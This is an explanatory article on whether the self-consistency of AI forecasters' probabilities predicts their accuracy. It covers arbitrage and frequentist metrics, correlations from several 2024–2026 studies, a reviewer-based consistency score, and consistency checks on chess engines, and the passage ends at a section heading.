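| EXPEVIDENCE | An event's probability is the weighted average of its probabilities with and without a second event | $P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,(1 - P(B))$ |

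For each kind of check, every forecaster except o1-preview answered 200 sets built from the scraped questions and 300 built from the news questions, for a total of 5,000 sets. The researchers gave o1-preview only 50 sets per check because it was so expensive. They asked the models each question separately and included the detailed rules for resolving it and the relevant dates. The models couldn't search for news.

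The researchers used two prompts. The basic one asked only for a probability. The other asked the model to write out its reasoning first, and GPT-4o-mini then extracted the probability from the text. The printed version of the second prompt has one instruction backwards, telling the model to give a small probability if "no" is unlikely. The models probably interpreted it as intended, but the mistake may have caused some errors.

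The test had 15 forecasters, each a model paired with a prompt. Paleka and colleagues left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model with the basic prompt. They thought including such forecasters would unfairly favour their hypothesis, since one that was both very inaccurate and very inconsistent could have raised the correlation by itself. Their plots show 14 forecasters for the scraped questions, including five models that appear once with each prompt, and 12 for the news questions. The exclusion makes the test more cautious but less like real use, because an evaluator whose questions have no answers yet can't tell which forecasters are least accurate and so can't leave them out.

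### Pricing a contradiction

The arbitrage metric treats a forecaster's probabilities as a bookmaker's prices and measures the size of a violation as the largest profit a trader can guarantee. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic market maker, a bookmaker whose prices move as people trade. If the prices were fixed, a trader who spotted a contradiction could repeat the same winning bets forever, and even the smallest contradiction would be worth an unlimited profit. In their market, a trader who moves the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives log *p*₁ − log *p*₀ if the event happens, and log(1 − *p*₁) − log(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't.

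Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it won't. The trader's best plan is to lower the first price to about 0.4495 and the second to about 0.5505, so that they add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first trade and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way.

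The general formula for negation follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* and *q* be the stated probabilities that the event will and won't happen, and let *r* and 1 − *r* be the trader's new prices. The trader's total profit is

$$2\log r - \log\big[p(1-q)\big] \ \text{ if the event happens, and } \ 2\log(1-r) - \log\big[(1-p)q\big] \ \text{ if not.}$$

Raising *r* increases one profit and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. Call this common value *V*. Solving the two expressions for *r* and 1 − *r*, and using the fact that these add up to 1, gives

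$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

For 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots add up to about 0.995, and *V* is about 0.01. If *p* and *q* add up to 1, the square roots do too, and *V* is zero. For each of the ten checks, the researchers counted any set with a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. They compare a violation of 0.01 to giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election.

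The second measure, the frequentist metric, compares a discrepancy with the random variation expected from the hypothetical forecaster who runs a simulator of the world. For negation, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\frac{|p + q - 1|}{\sqrt{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}}.$$

This gives about 0.143 for 0.5 and 0.6, just over the pass mark of 0.129.

Nearly the same answers fail on both metrics, but the metrics weight large failures differently. A forecaster who gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8 gets an arbitrage score of about 0.45, which is 44 times the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The frequentist score for the same pair is about 1.06, which is seven times the score for 0.5 and 0.6. A few extreme contradictions can therefore dominate a forecaster's average arbitrage score, while the average frequentist score depends more on the forecaster's typical answers.

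### How closely did consistency follow accuracy?

The table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues write it as *R*, the usual symbol for the Pearson coefficient. The rows are sorted from highest to lowest arbitrage correlation on the news questions, except for the last row, which uses each forecaster's average over all ten checks.

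| Check | Scraped questions, arbitrage | Scraped questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| COND | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
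| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| OR | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| NEGATION | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

All the correlations on the scraped questions were positive, though some were close to zero. On the news questions, five of the 20 correlations were negative, and the average for a single check fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on the arbitrage metric and from 0.60 to 0.31 on the frequentist metric. The forecasters' accuracy varied more on the news questions, where Brier scores in the researchers' plots run from about 0.14 to 0.24, than on the scraped questions, where they run from about 0.17 to 0.23. The drop therefore can't be explained by the forecasters being almost equally accurate, which can weaken a correlation.

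Combining the ten checks worked better than using a typical one. It also protected against choosing a bad check, since the combined score never had a negative correlation. But an evaluator who had known in advance to use COND would have done better with it alone, because it had a higher correlation than the combined score in all four columns. On the news questions, AND, BUT and CONDCOND also had higher correlations than the combined score.

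Some of the variation comes from the choice of metric. On the scraped questions, EXPEVIDENCE had a correlation of 0.20 under the arbitrage metric and 0.77 under the frequentist metric for the same forecasts. For BUT, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.67. This is likely because a few very large violations distorted the arbitrage averages. The combined score also had higher correlations under the frequentist metric on both sets of questions.

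How well the word "strong" describes these correlations depends on the score and the set of questions. Paleka and colleagues wrote in the abstract they gave the conference website that their metrics "correlate strongly" with Brier scores. The abstracts of the January 2025 revision of their preprint and of the published conference paper say only "correlate", although a heading in both versions keeps "strongly". "Strongly" fits the combined frequentist score on the scraped questions, where a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to about 72% of the variation in Brier scores. It fits the combined arbitrage score on the news questions much less well, because the correlation there is 0.49, which corresponds to about 24%.

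The Brier scores also depend on how recent each model's training data is. Newer data contains more information about the summer of 2024, so a weaker model trained on it can beat a stronger one trained on older data. Newer data needn't make a model's answers more consistent, so this effect probably weakened the correlations. But general ability accounts for part of the correlation. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

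All of these correlations compare models rather than individual forecasts. The researchers also describe how to build consistency checks around a single question. An evaluator could use these checks to test whether a model's more consistent forecasts are also more accurate, but the researchers don't report such a test.

### Why COND did well and NEGATION didn't

Paleka and colleagues call the checks on conditional probabilities the best proxies for forecasting performance. This may be because these checks are harder, since the model has to account for how two events are connected. But the EXPEVIDENCE check also uses conditional probabilities, and its correlations on the news questions were close to zero, while the BUT check, which uses none, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.77.

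BUT, COND and CONDCOND are the only checks that a forecaster fails by answering 50% to everything. The table compares their average correlations with those of the other seven.

| Average correlation | Scraped questions, arbitrage | Scraped questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUT, COND and CONDCOND | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
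| The other seven checks | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

On the news questions, nearly all the evidence about accuracy came from these three checks and AND. This makes sense if weaker models tend to hedge, because hedging would make them look worse on COND and better on NEGATION. A model with little information about two events may give about 0.5 to the first, 0.5 to the second given the first, and 0.5 to both happening. The first two answers imply 0.25 for both, so the model has a COND violation of about 0.07, seven times the pass mark. If it also gives 0.5 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, it passes NEGATION perfectly, while a model with more information that gives 0.85 to the event and 0.25 to its negation fails.

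This explanation is incomplete, because the 50% forecaster passes both the AND and OR checks. AND had correlations of at least 0.54 in every column, while OR had some of the worst correlations.

A tendency to answer "no" could explain the difference between AND and OR. The researchers created most of the news questions by swapping other companies, countries or crops into existing ones, and many of the resulting events probably never happened. If so, a forecaster that gave low probabilities to almost everything would get a good Brier score. It would also tend to pass AND, which mainly requires a low enough probability for "both". But it would fail OR if its probability for "at least one" was too low, and NEGATION if it gave low probabilities to both an event and its negation. AND would then correlate positively with Brier scores, while OR and NEGATION would correlate negatively, as they did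 on the news questions.

Paleka and colleagues don't explain why the sign changed, and they didn't test this idea. But one of their other results fits it. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's news forecasts to agree better with its answers to the negated questions, its Brier score got worse.

COND's 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for individual checks, so it is probably partly due to luck. Its correlations on the news questions, 0.71 and 0.69, are a better guide to what an evaluator might expect from a new set of questions. Even those came from mostly the same forecasters, so they don't show that COND would work as well with other models. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) uses COND in its forecasting tests because of the correlation with accuracy in this study.

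### A reasoning model that often contradicted itself

Paleka and colleagues describe o1-mini as one of the best reasoning models of its time, yet on the scraped questions it failed 58% of the NEGATION checks and 56% of the PARAPHRASE checks under the arbitrage metric. Its average NEGATION violation was 0.07, the same as a forecaster would get by giving 0.5 to an event and 0.75 to its negation. It did best on AND and CONSEQUENCE, with failure rates of 24% and 27%. These checks are easier to pass because they allow a range of answers, while NEGATION requires the two probabilities to sum to exactly 1.

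On the news questions, o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that answered without writing out its reasoning first. Over the ten checks, o1-mini's average violation was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini.

| Check (news questions, arbitrage) | o1-mini: average violation | o1-mini: failed | GPT-4o-mini: average violation | GPT-4o-mini: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 0.08 | 52% | 0.036 | 43% |
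| PARAPHRASE | 0.06 | 53% | 0.013 | 27% |
| COND | 0.07 | 66% | 0.062 | 88% |
| CONDCOND | 0.04 | 54% | 0.084 | 85% |

Which model an evaluator would have preferred depends on the consistency check used. GPT-4o-mini did much better than o1-mini on PARAPHRASE but failed COND and CONDCOND more often. We would expect this if GPT-4o-mini hedged more and o1-mini gave more definite and more variable probabilities.

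Models newer than those of 2024 still contradict themselves in these ways. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, gave incompatible probabilities to related events.

### Questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also published a set of 3,000 checks, 300 of each kind, built from their 900 questions about events up to 2028. One question is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before 2028. Another is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union by then.

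These questions have no answers yet for a model to learn in training, so accidental exposure to them does less harm than with an ordinary test. A developer could still train a model to pass these particular checks, and the researchers suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version.

Paleka and colleagues ran only one forecaster on the set, GPT-4o with written reasoning. Its average violation was 0.029 on the arbitrage metric and 0.172 on the frequentist metric. Under the arbitrage metric, it failed 49% of the NEGATION checks and 66% of the COND checks, but only 7% of the CONSEQUENCE checks. Later models can be compared against these figures, but they don't show that consistency predicts accuracy over several years. The correlations came from forecasts covering a few months in 2024. Paleka and colleagues hypothesize that the relationship extends to longer periods, and they call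 the set a "working prototype".

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, later used the same checks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Before any extra training, its average violations were 0.031 and 0.172, almost the same as GPT-4o's. The researchers then trained it on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, rewarding it for correct answers and well-judged probabilities but not for consistency. The trained model made more accurate forecasts about events between May and August 2025. Its violations on the 2028 questions fell to 0.026 and 0.165, reductions of about 15% and 4%. The paper's main text gives much larger reductions of 44% and 19%, but the detailed results don't support them.

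The direction of the change matches the 2024 correlations, since the model became both more accurate and, on average, more consistent. The individual checks match less well. COND violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric but only 2% on the frequentist metric, and CONDCOND violations hardly changed on either. The largest improvements were on AND and CONSEQUENCE, where arbitrage violations fell by 75% and 67%. NEGATION violations rose by 46%, so an evaluator who checked only negation would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

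## Does the link hold for the forecasting models of 2026?

Two studies of newer models found correlations at or above the top of the 2024 range, which was 0.49 to 0.85 for the combined scores. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar reported a correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models that forecast stock returns. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, also from 2026, gives 0.85 for nine AI agents that researched questions about world events. Both figures are rank correlations, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 2024 ones.

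Both results are weaker than they look. Stock returns are so hard to predict that both of Andrews and Sarkar's scores may mostly reflect errors in the stated numbers. FutureSearch relied on a language model to judge which forecasts were inconsistent.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar picked two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, with the dates but without the company's name, and asked about the next day's return. They measured returns in standard deviations of those 60 daily returns and divided the possible values into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

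Four ranges can combine into 16 events, or 14 without the impossible event and the certain one. One example is "the return falls between −1 and 1". The researchers asked the models about each event in a separate session. The 15 models included five versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and several open models, so most were much newer than those in the 2024 study.

To score coherence, they imagine a trader who can buy or sell a contract on each event. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens, and its price is the probability the model stated. Let *b*ᵢ be the number of contracts the trader buys on event *i* (negative if the trader sells), *p*ᵢ the stated probability, and *M*ᵢⱼ equal to 1 if event *i* happens when the return falls in range *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee:

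$$\max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_{14}|\,\le\,1}\ \ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{14} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The minimum is the trader's profit in the worst range, and the maximum is the highest worst-case profit that any allowed set of bets can guarantee. The limit on total bets keeps the profit finite, since the prices here are fixed. The profit and all the limits are linear in the bets, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

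In the example from the first section, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The trader buys a third of a contract on each of the first two events and sells a third of a contract on the last. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722, so the trader starts with a gain of 0.0111. The trader keeps this gain whatever the return is, because if it falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased contracts pays what the trader owes on the sold one, and if it falls outside that range, no contract pays.

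The same number measures how far the model was from coherence. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the last by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. The first two then sum to the third, apart from rounding, and no smaller change would achieve this.

To see why the profit can't exceed this distance, suppose some coherent set of probabilities lies within *d* of every price. If those probabilities were the true ones, the trader would expect to make at most *d* per contract, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one. It follows from the minimax theorem in game theory that the trader can always reach this limit.

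The program checks all 14 answers together, so it finds contradictions that pairwise checks miss. For example, if three rival candidates are each priced at 50%, a trader who sells a third of a contract on each makes a sure profit of about 0.17. Checking the whole set is quick here because there are only four possible outcomes. But adding events can raise the score and never lower it, so comparisons between models are fair only on the same set of questions.

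### What the 15 models scored

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per contract. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, about a hundred times as much. To make Mistral's 14 probabilities for a typical stock-day coherent, at least one would have had to change by about 20 percentage points.

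The models were much closer in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, but their rankings by consistency and by accuracy still largely agreed. The Spearman correlation was 0.91, which for 15 models means that a model's places in the two rankings typically differed by slightly less than two.

Andrews and Sarkar also compared all 105 possible pairs of models. With 95% confidence, they could tell the models apart by coherence in 101 pairs, but by accuracy in only 32. Coherence is therefore more precise for the same number of questions, which is useful when choosing between similar models. But this doesn't show that coherence ranks those models correctly, since average answer length would probably separate most pairs too. The evidence that coherence is related to accuracy comes from the correlation.

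### Knowledge of the market, or noise in the numbers?

Daily stock returns are close to unpredictable, so a better forecaster would have had little advantage. Suppose returns follow a bell curve, and a forecaster knows this but nothing about any particular stock. It would give the four ranges probabilities of about 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16, and add these to get the probabilities of the other events. Its average Brier score over the 14 events would be about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range.

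Real returns tend to cluster more closely around zero. If three-quarters of them fell between −1 and 1, a forecaster who knew only that proportion could expect a score of about 0.196, roughly the same as the best model in the test. The accuracy ranking may therefore mainly reflect how far each model's forecasts strayed from sensible base rates.

Random errors would worsen both accuracy and coherence. If a model takes good base rates and adds errors unrelated to the outcome, its expected Brier score rises by the average squared error. Errors of about 14 percentage points would account for the whole gap between the best and worst models. The same errors would stop the probabilities from adding up. Since Andrews and Sarkar calculated both scores from the same answers, one bad probability could worsen both.

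GPT-OSS-120B's errors differ from one question to the next, so they don't cancel out when the trader combines the questions. This can happen even if the errors stay the same from run to run, and the model's answers rarely changed between runs.

Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is mathematically guaranteed. Making an incoherent set of probabilities coherent lowers its total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. For Mistral Small 3.2, the avoidable loss is at least 0.1994² ÷ 14, or about 0.003 per question. This is around 15% of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores. The true share could be much larger, because this calculation assumes that only one of the 14 probabilities had to move.

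If errors of this kind explain the correlation, the study is still good evidence that coherence checks can detect sloppy probabilities. It is weaker evidence that coherence predicts accuracy on questions about elections or wars, where forecasters also differ in what they know.

Memorization is another possible explanation. Andrews and Sarkar note that several models were trained on data from after the test period, though GPT-OSS-120B wasn't. A model that had memorized an outcome would be both accurate and coherent, which would raise the correlation. None of the models can have memorized much, since their Brier scores were all around 0.2 and perfect memorization would give zero. But memorizing just 5% of the outcomes would improve a model's score by about 0.01, half the gap between the worst model and the best.

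### A phone battery at 70%

The coherence score also depends on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the stock. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-120B with one of seven short notes from the user added to the prompt. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes saying that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70% or that the user felt optimistic. Notes saying that the user's phone battery was at 70% or that the user had drunk coffee that morning also made the answers less coherent.

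Giving the model the company's name and a news headline from that day raised incoherence, while listing how often past returns had landed in each range lowered it. A headline might improve individual forecasts but make the set less coherent, because the model may give it more weight in one question than in another.

A tenfold change within one model is large compared with a hundredfold difference across 15 models. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that they haven't shown that the models would keep the same order under other prompts. An evaluator who wants to rank models should at least give them all the same prompts, and preferably repeat the test with several versions of the prompts.

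The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns on single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the figure for the next day. Evaluators can therefore measure coherence on questions nobody can grade yet, but this doesn't tell them whether coherence still predicts accuracy that far ahead.

### Forecasts that obey the rules but make no sense together

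FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and tests its systems on questions that have already resolved. Each agent combines a language model with software that searches a frozen copy of the web from before the outcome. The company's benchmark, BTF-3, has 1,907 questions, 1,515 of which have yes-or-no answers. All nine agents answered 1,430 of those 1,515. Each forecast typically took several minutes and cost about a dollar.

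Even with this many outcomes, Brier scores separated only 22 of the 36 pairs of agents. The agents in second to fifth place were within 0.004 of each other, and FutureSearch couldn't tell which of them was best. The number of questions needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many. A consistency score that could rank such agents without outcomes would save a lot of time and money.

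FutureSearch decided against simple logical checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. It argues that these checks catch only very bad forecasters and that frontier agents "rarely fail them outright", but it gives no failure rates. The GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested had large violations. Its average squared violation on negated questions was 0.047, equivalent to every pair of probabilities missing 100% by about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more rival outcomes, the equivalent miss was about 47 points.

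Some capable agents clearly still fail simple consistency checks, although GPT-5.1 is older than the models FutureSearch tested and a few extreme cases can inflate a squared average. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* itself warns that an agent answering one question at a time can give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

FutureSearch's better argument is that many inconsistencies don't violate any law of probability. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. The second event implies the first, and 7% is less than 8%, so the agent passes the logical check. But the forecasts also imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is a seven-in-eight chance that Austria will be among its targets. The company thinks a sensible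 correction would raise the first probability slightly and lower the second a lot.

To find such cases, a reviewing model groups related questions into themes and compares the agent's forecasts with a single view of the world for each theme, which FutureSearch's *Does each forecaster hold one world model?* calls a "house view". The reviewer then revises the forecasts that don't fit, working in date order so that each revision draws only on questions the agent could already have seen. The consistency score is how far the reviewer moved each forecast on average, in percentage points, and lower is better. Most questions had no related questions, so the reviewer left their forecasts unchanged, and the score depends on the rest.

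Of the nine agents, the one built on Claude Opus 5 ranked first in both consistency and accuracy, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 ranked last in both. They moved 0.96 and 2.04 points per question, respectively. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all nine agents was 0.85. Consistency scores separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, four more than Brier scores did.

Much of that correlation comes from the two ends of the ranking. If 0.85 is a Spearman coefficient, removing Opus 5 would reduce it to about 0.79, and removing Sonnet 5 as well would leave about 0.68 for the seven agents in between. An evaluator would most need help ranking those seven, since accuracy alone can't put them in a clear order. The test also covers fewer than nine independent models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each appear more than once, with different software or settings.

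Opus 5 provides a small additional test. An earlier version of FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* had already reported the link between consistency and accuracy for eight agents, and Opus 5 then ranked first on both when it was added. However, its training data runs to May 2026, closer to the dates of the questions than any other agent's. FutureSearch tested it for leaked outcomes and found none, but still treats its ranking as provisional.

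### Consistency, or agreement with the reviewer?

The main doubt about FutureSearch's score is that it depends partly on the reviewer's own knowledge. Noticing the problem with the Austria forecast takes some knowledge of Europe, even if it takes no forecasting talent, as FutureSearch says. If the second question were about Moldova, where Russia already has troops, the same 8% and 7% might look reasonable. The logical relation between the questions would not change, so only the reviewer's beliefs about the two countries would decide whether the agent lost points.

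A score like this could predict accuracy without measuring consistency at all. If an event has a true probability *t*, the expected Brier score of a forecast *p* is

$$(p-t)^2 + t(1-t).$$

The second term is the same for every agent, so agents differ only in how far their forecasts are from *t*. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, its revised probability will tend to be close to *t*, so the distance it moves a forecast will be a rough estimate of that forecast's error. The reviewer's revisions slightly improved the average score of all nine agents, which is some evidence that it was a good forecaster.

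FutureSearch could test this by having the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones. If those revisions predicted accuracy as well as the original revisions did, comparing the questions with each other would have added nothing. The published analysis has no such control. It also doesn't name the reviewing model, and a reviewer might make fewer changes to forecasts from a model that would make similar forecasts to its own. If the reviewer's training data included the outcomes, its revisions could reflect what actually happened, even though it worked in date order.

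An evaluator can reasonably use the score to predict accuracy, whatever it measures, as long as the reviewer forecasts at least as well as the agents. But if an agent knows more than the reviewer, its best forecasts may be the ones that the reviewer finds hardest to reconcile, and its extra knowledge would then be scored as inconsistency. A purely logical check avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about Russia.

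FutureSearch also offers a general reason to expect the link. It argues that forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if each is defensible alone and all are wrong in a coordinated way, and that producing such a set "takes effort". But FutureSearch underrates how easily errors can be coordinated, even though its own product is built on the assumption that major events have shared causes. An agent that wrongly expects a ceasefire to hold will, without any effort, make consistent mistakes about oil prices, refugees and the next election.

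FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result, because the reviewing step is part of the forecaster it sells. It also built the benchmark and the consistency score and ran the agents. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the benchmark in *BTF-3* but takes the results from FutureSearch's own page, so the listing isn't a replication. FutureSearch acknowledges in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that a team can overfit a benchmark it develops against, and it uses live tournaments run by others as a safeguard. Those tournaments test its forecaster, but they don't test whether its consistency score predicts accuracy.

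### A similar link in population estimates

The correlation also appears on questions that don't involve forecasting. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked language models for the populations of small areas around Chicago. The US census divides the country into tracts and each tract into block groups, so a tract's population must equal the sum of its block groups. The researchers asked six models separately about each of 30 tracts and their 89 block groups. They ran one model at three levels of reasoning effort and another at two, for a total of nine settings.

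In the two main settings, the sum of a model's block-group estimates typically differed from its tract estimate by about 12% or 13%. Random variation between runs would have produced a difference of only about 5% or 6%. Across the nine settings, those with larger discrepancies tended to have less accurate tract estimates (Spearman correlation of 0.83).

The researchers attribute the inconsistency to how a model responds when it knows little about an area, which is to give an estimate close to the typical size for that kind of area. This is sensible for each question alone, but the estimates then don't add up. If every block group gets roughly the same estimate, the total is too high for a tract with five block groups and too low for a tract with two. Ordinary regressions that estimated one area at a time were about as inconsistent as the best language models and about as accurate. Inconsistency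 can therefore be a symptom of missing information rather than just noise, which would give it a real connection with accuracy.

The study also includes an extreme counterexample, a method that multiplies each area's size by the county's average population density. Its estimates always add up, but its typical error for a tract was 62%, compared with 15% and 17% for the two main models.

The link also did not help to choose between settings of the best model. As GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, its inconsistency rose from 12.0% to 12.6% to 13.4%, while its tract error went from 15.0% to 19.1% to 14.7%. These differences may be due to chance, but an evaluator who chose the most consistent setting would have picked low effort, when high effort was the most accurate.

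### When the rankings disagree

Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, found no stable link between consistency scores and accuracy. To get around the problem of unknown true probabilities, they invented 1,000 small worlds in which the right answer can be calculated. In one example, a world contains four groups of 67, 85, 9 and 79 members, and a piece of evidence has a probability of 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2 in the respective groups. Multiplying each group's size by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5. The first two weights add up to 110 and all four to 158.5, so the probability that a member belongs to one of the first two groups, given the evidence, is 110/158.5, or about 0.694.

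They tested four systems: Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities for decisions; Kev, an open model with a similar purpose; and two versions of the small language model Qwen3.5-4B, from before and after the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The table ranks them by accuracy on the full set of categories in each world and gives their average violations on three checks. The last row gives the Spearman correlation between the accuracy ranking and each consistency ranking, calculated from these averages.

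| System | Accuracy rank | Event and its complement should add up to 1 | Two ways of asking should agree | Event should equal the sum of its parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 1 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Jev | 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, after extra training | 3 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Qwen, before extra training | 4 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with accuracy | | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

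Four systems are too few to estimate a correlation, and three of them are based on the same family of models. But the pattern resembles the 2024 results, in which the choice of check could change the sign of the correlation. Some of the violations also reflected the answer format more than probability. When Chen and Li swapped the order of "yes" and "no", along with the labels attached to them, the trained Qwen model's average violation on complements fell from 0.80 to 0.44.

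Because the right answers are known, Chen and Li could also measure how much of the error an inconsistency reveals. If a system gives two different probabilities for the same event, the average error of the two must be at least half the gap between them. In the example above, Jev answered 0.84 when asked directly and 0.97 when choosing between two options. Half the gap is 0.065, but the average error was about 0.21, so the inconsistency revealed less than a third of the error.

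Over all 1,000 worlds, the share revealed was 52% for Jev and 11% for Kev. On these questions, Kev's two answers were closer together than Jev's, with an average gap of 0.06 compared with 0.19. But they were further from the truth, with an average error of 0.29 compared with 0.19.

Dragonevskiy also found that a summary score can hide large inconsistencies. The overconfident seven-billion-parameter model described earlier had a median guaranteed profit of just 0.0001 across the main checks, which would put it near the top of almost any ranking. But when he compared its answers about which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer with its answers to negated or reworded versions, the median was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. On capital cities it was zero. The model's answers were least consistent on the facts where its uncertainty was greatest.

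## Do stronger chess players evaluate positions more consistently?

When a chess engine searches more, it usually becomes both stronger and more consistent. But one engine can contradict itself several times as often as another of equal strength, so comparing the consistency of two different engines is a poor way to tell which is stronger. Among language models that evaluate chess positions, the more accurate ones tend to be more consistent, although the size of the correlation depends on how researchers count the positions a model fails to answer.

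Chess suits the question because its rules guarantee that certain positions have the same value. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it can't change its value. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the result either. Testers don't have to worry, as they do with paraphrases, that the two versions mean slightly different things. They can also measure an engine's strength directly by having it play many games.

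Strength isn't quite the same as accuracy, though. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, but for most positions nobody knows which. An engine can give positions the wrong scores and still play well, since it only needs to rank the best move first. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) similarly distinguishes superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position.

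### Four checks on Leela

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with a search of 400 nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play. A node is roughly one position the engine examines while looking ahead. For three checks, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The fourth check needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 boards at random, giving both sides the same four pieces.

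The table shows how often Leela's score changed by more than a given amount when it should have stayed the same, or nearly the same for recommended moves.

| Check | What the researchers did | Changed by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | Rotated or reflected a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | Played the move Leela recommended | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
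| Forced moves | Played the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | Swapped the positions of White and Black | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela's scores run from −1 to 1. If draws were impossible, a change of 0.5 could turn a 50% chance of winning into a 75% chance. Changes that large were rare, but they still occurred on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09%). The rate for board transformations is high partly because the researchers applied seven transformations to each board and recorded the largest difference, so there were seven chances to find an inconsistency on each board.

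The low rate for position mirroring probably reflects Leela's design more than its skill at chess. Leela's network receives each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the two sides hardly changes the input. An engine built this way would do well on this check even if it played badly.

One failure came from a master-level game with Black to move. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances dropped to zero, because the move is a blunder that lets White go for checkmate. Leela would have made the same mistake in a real game. A failed check normally can't show which of two scores is wrong, but here the checkmate shows that the first one was.

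Random sampling finds few of these failures. Fluri and colleagues also searched for boards that Leela scores differently after a half-turn, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the boards with the largest discrepancies. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the algorithm found differences of more than 0.75 on about 0.09% of the boards it tried, compared with 0.01% of random boards. An engine's violation rate therefore depends heavily on which positions the evaluator chooses, and two engines' rates can be compared only if they are tested on the same positions.

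### More search, fewer contradictions

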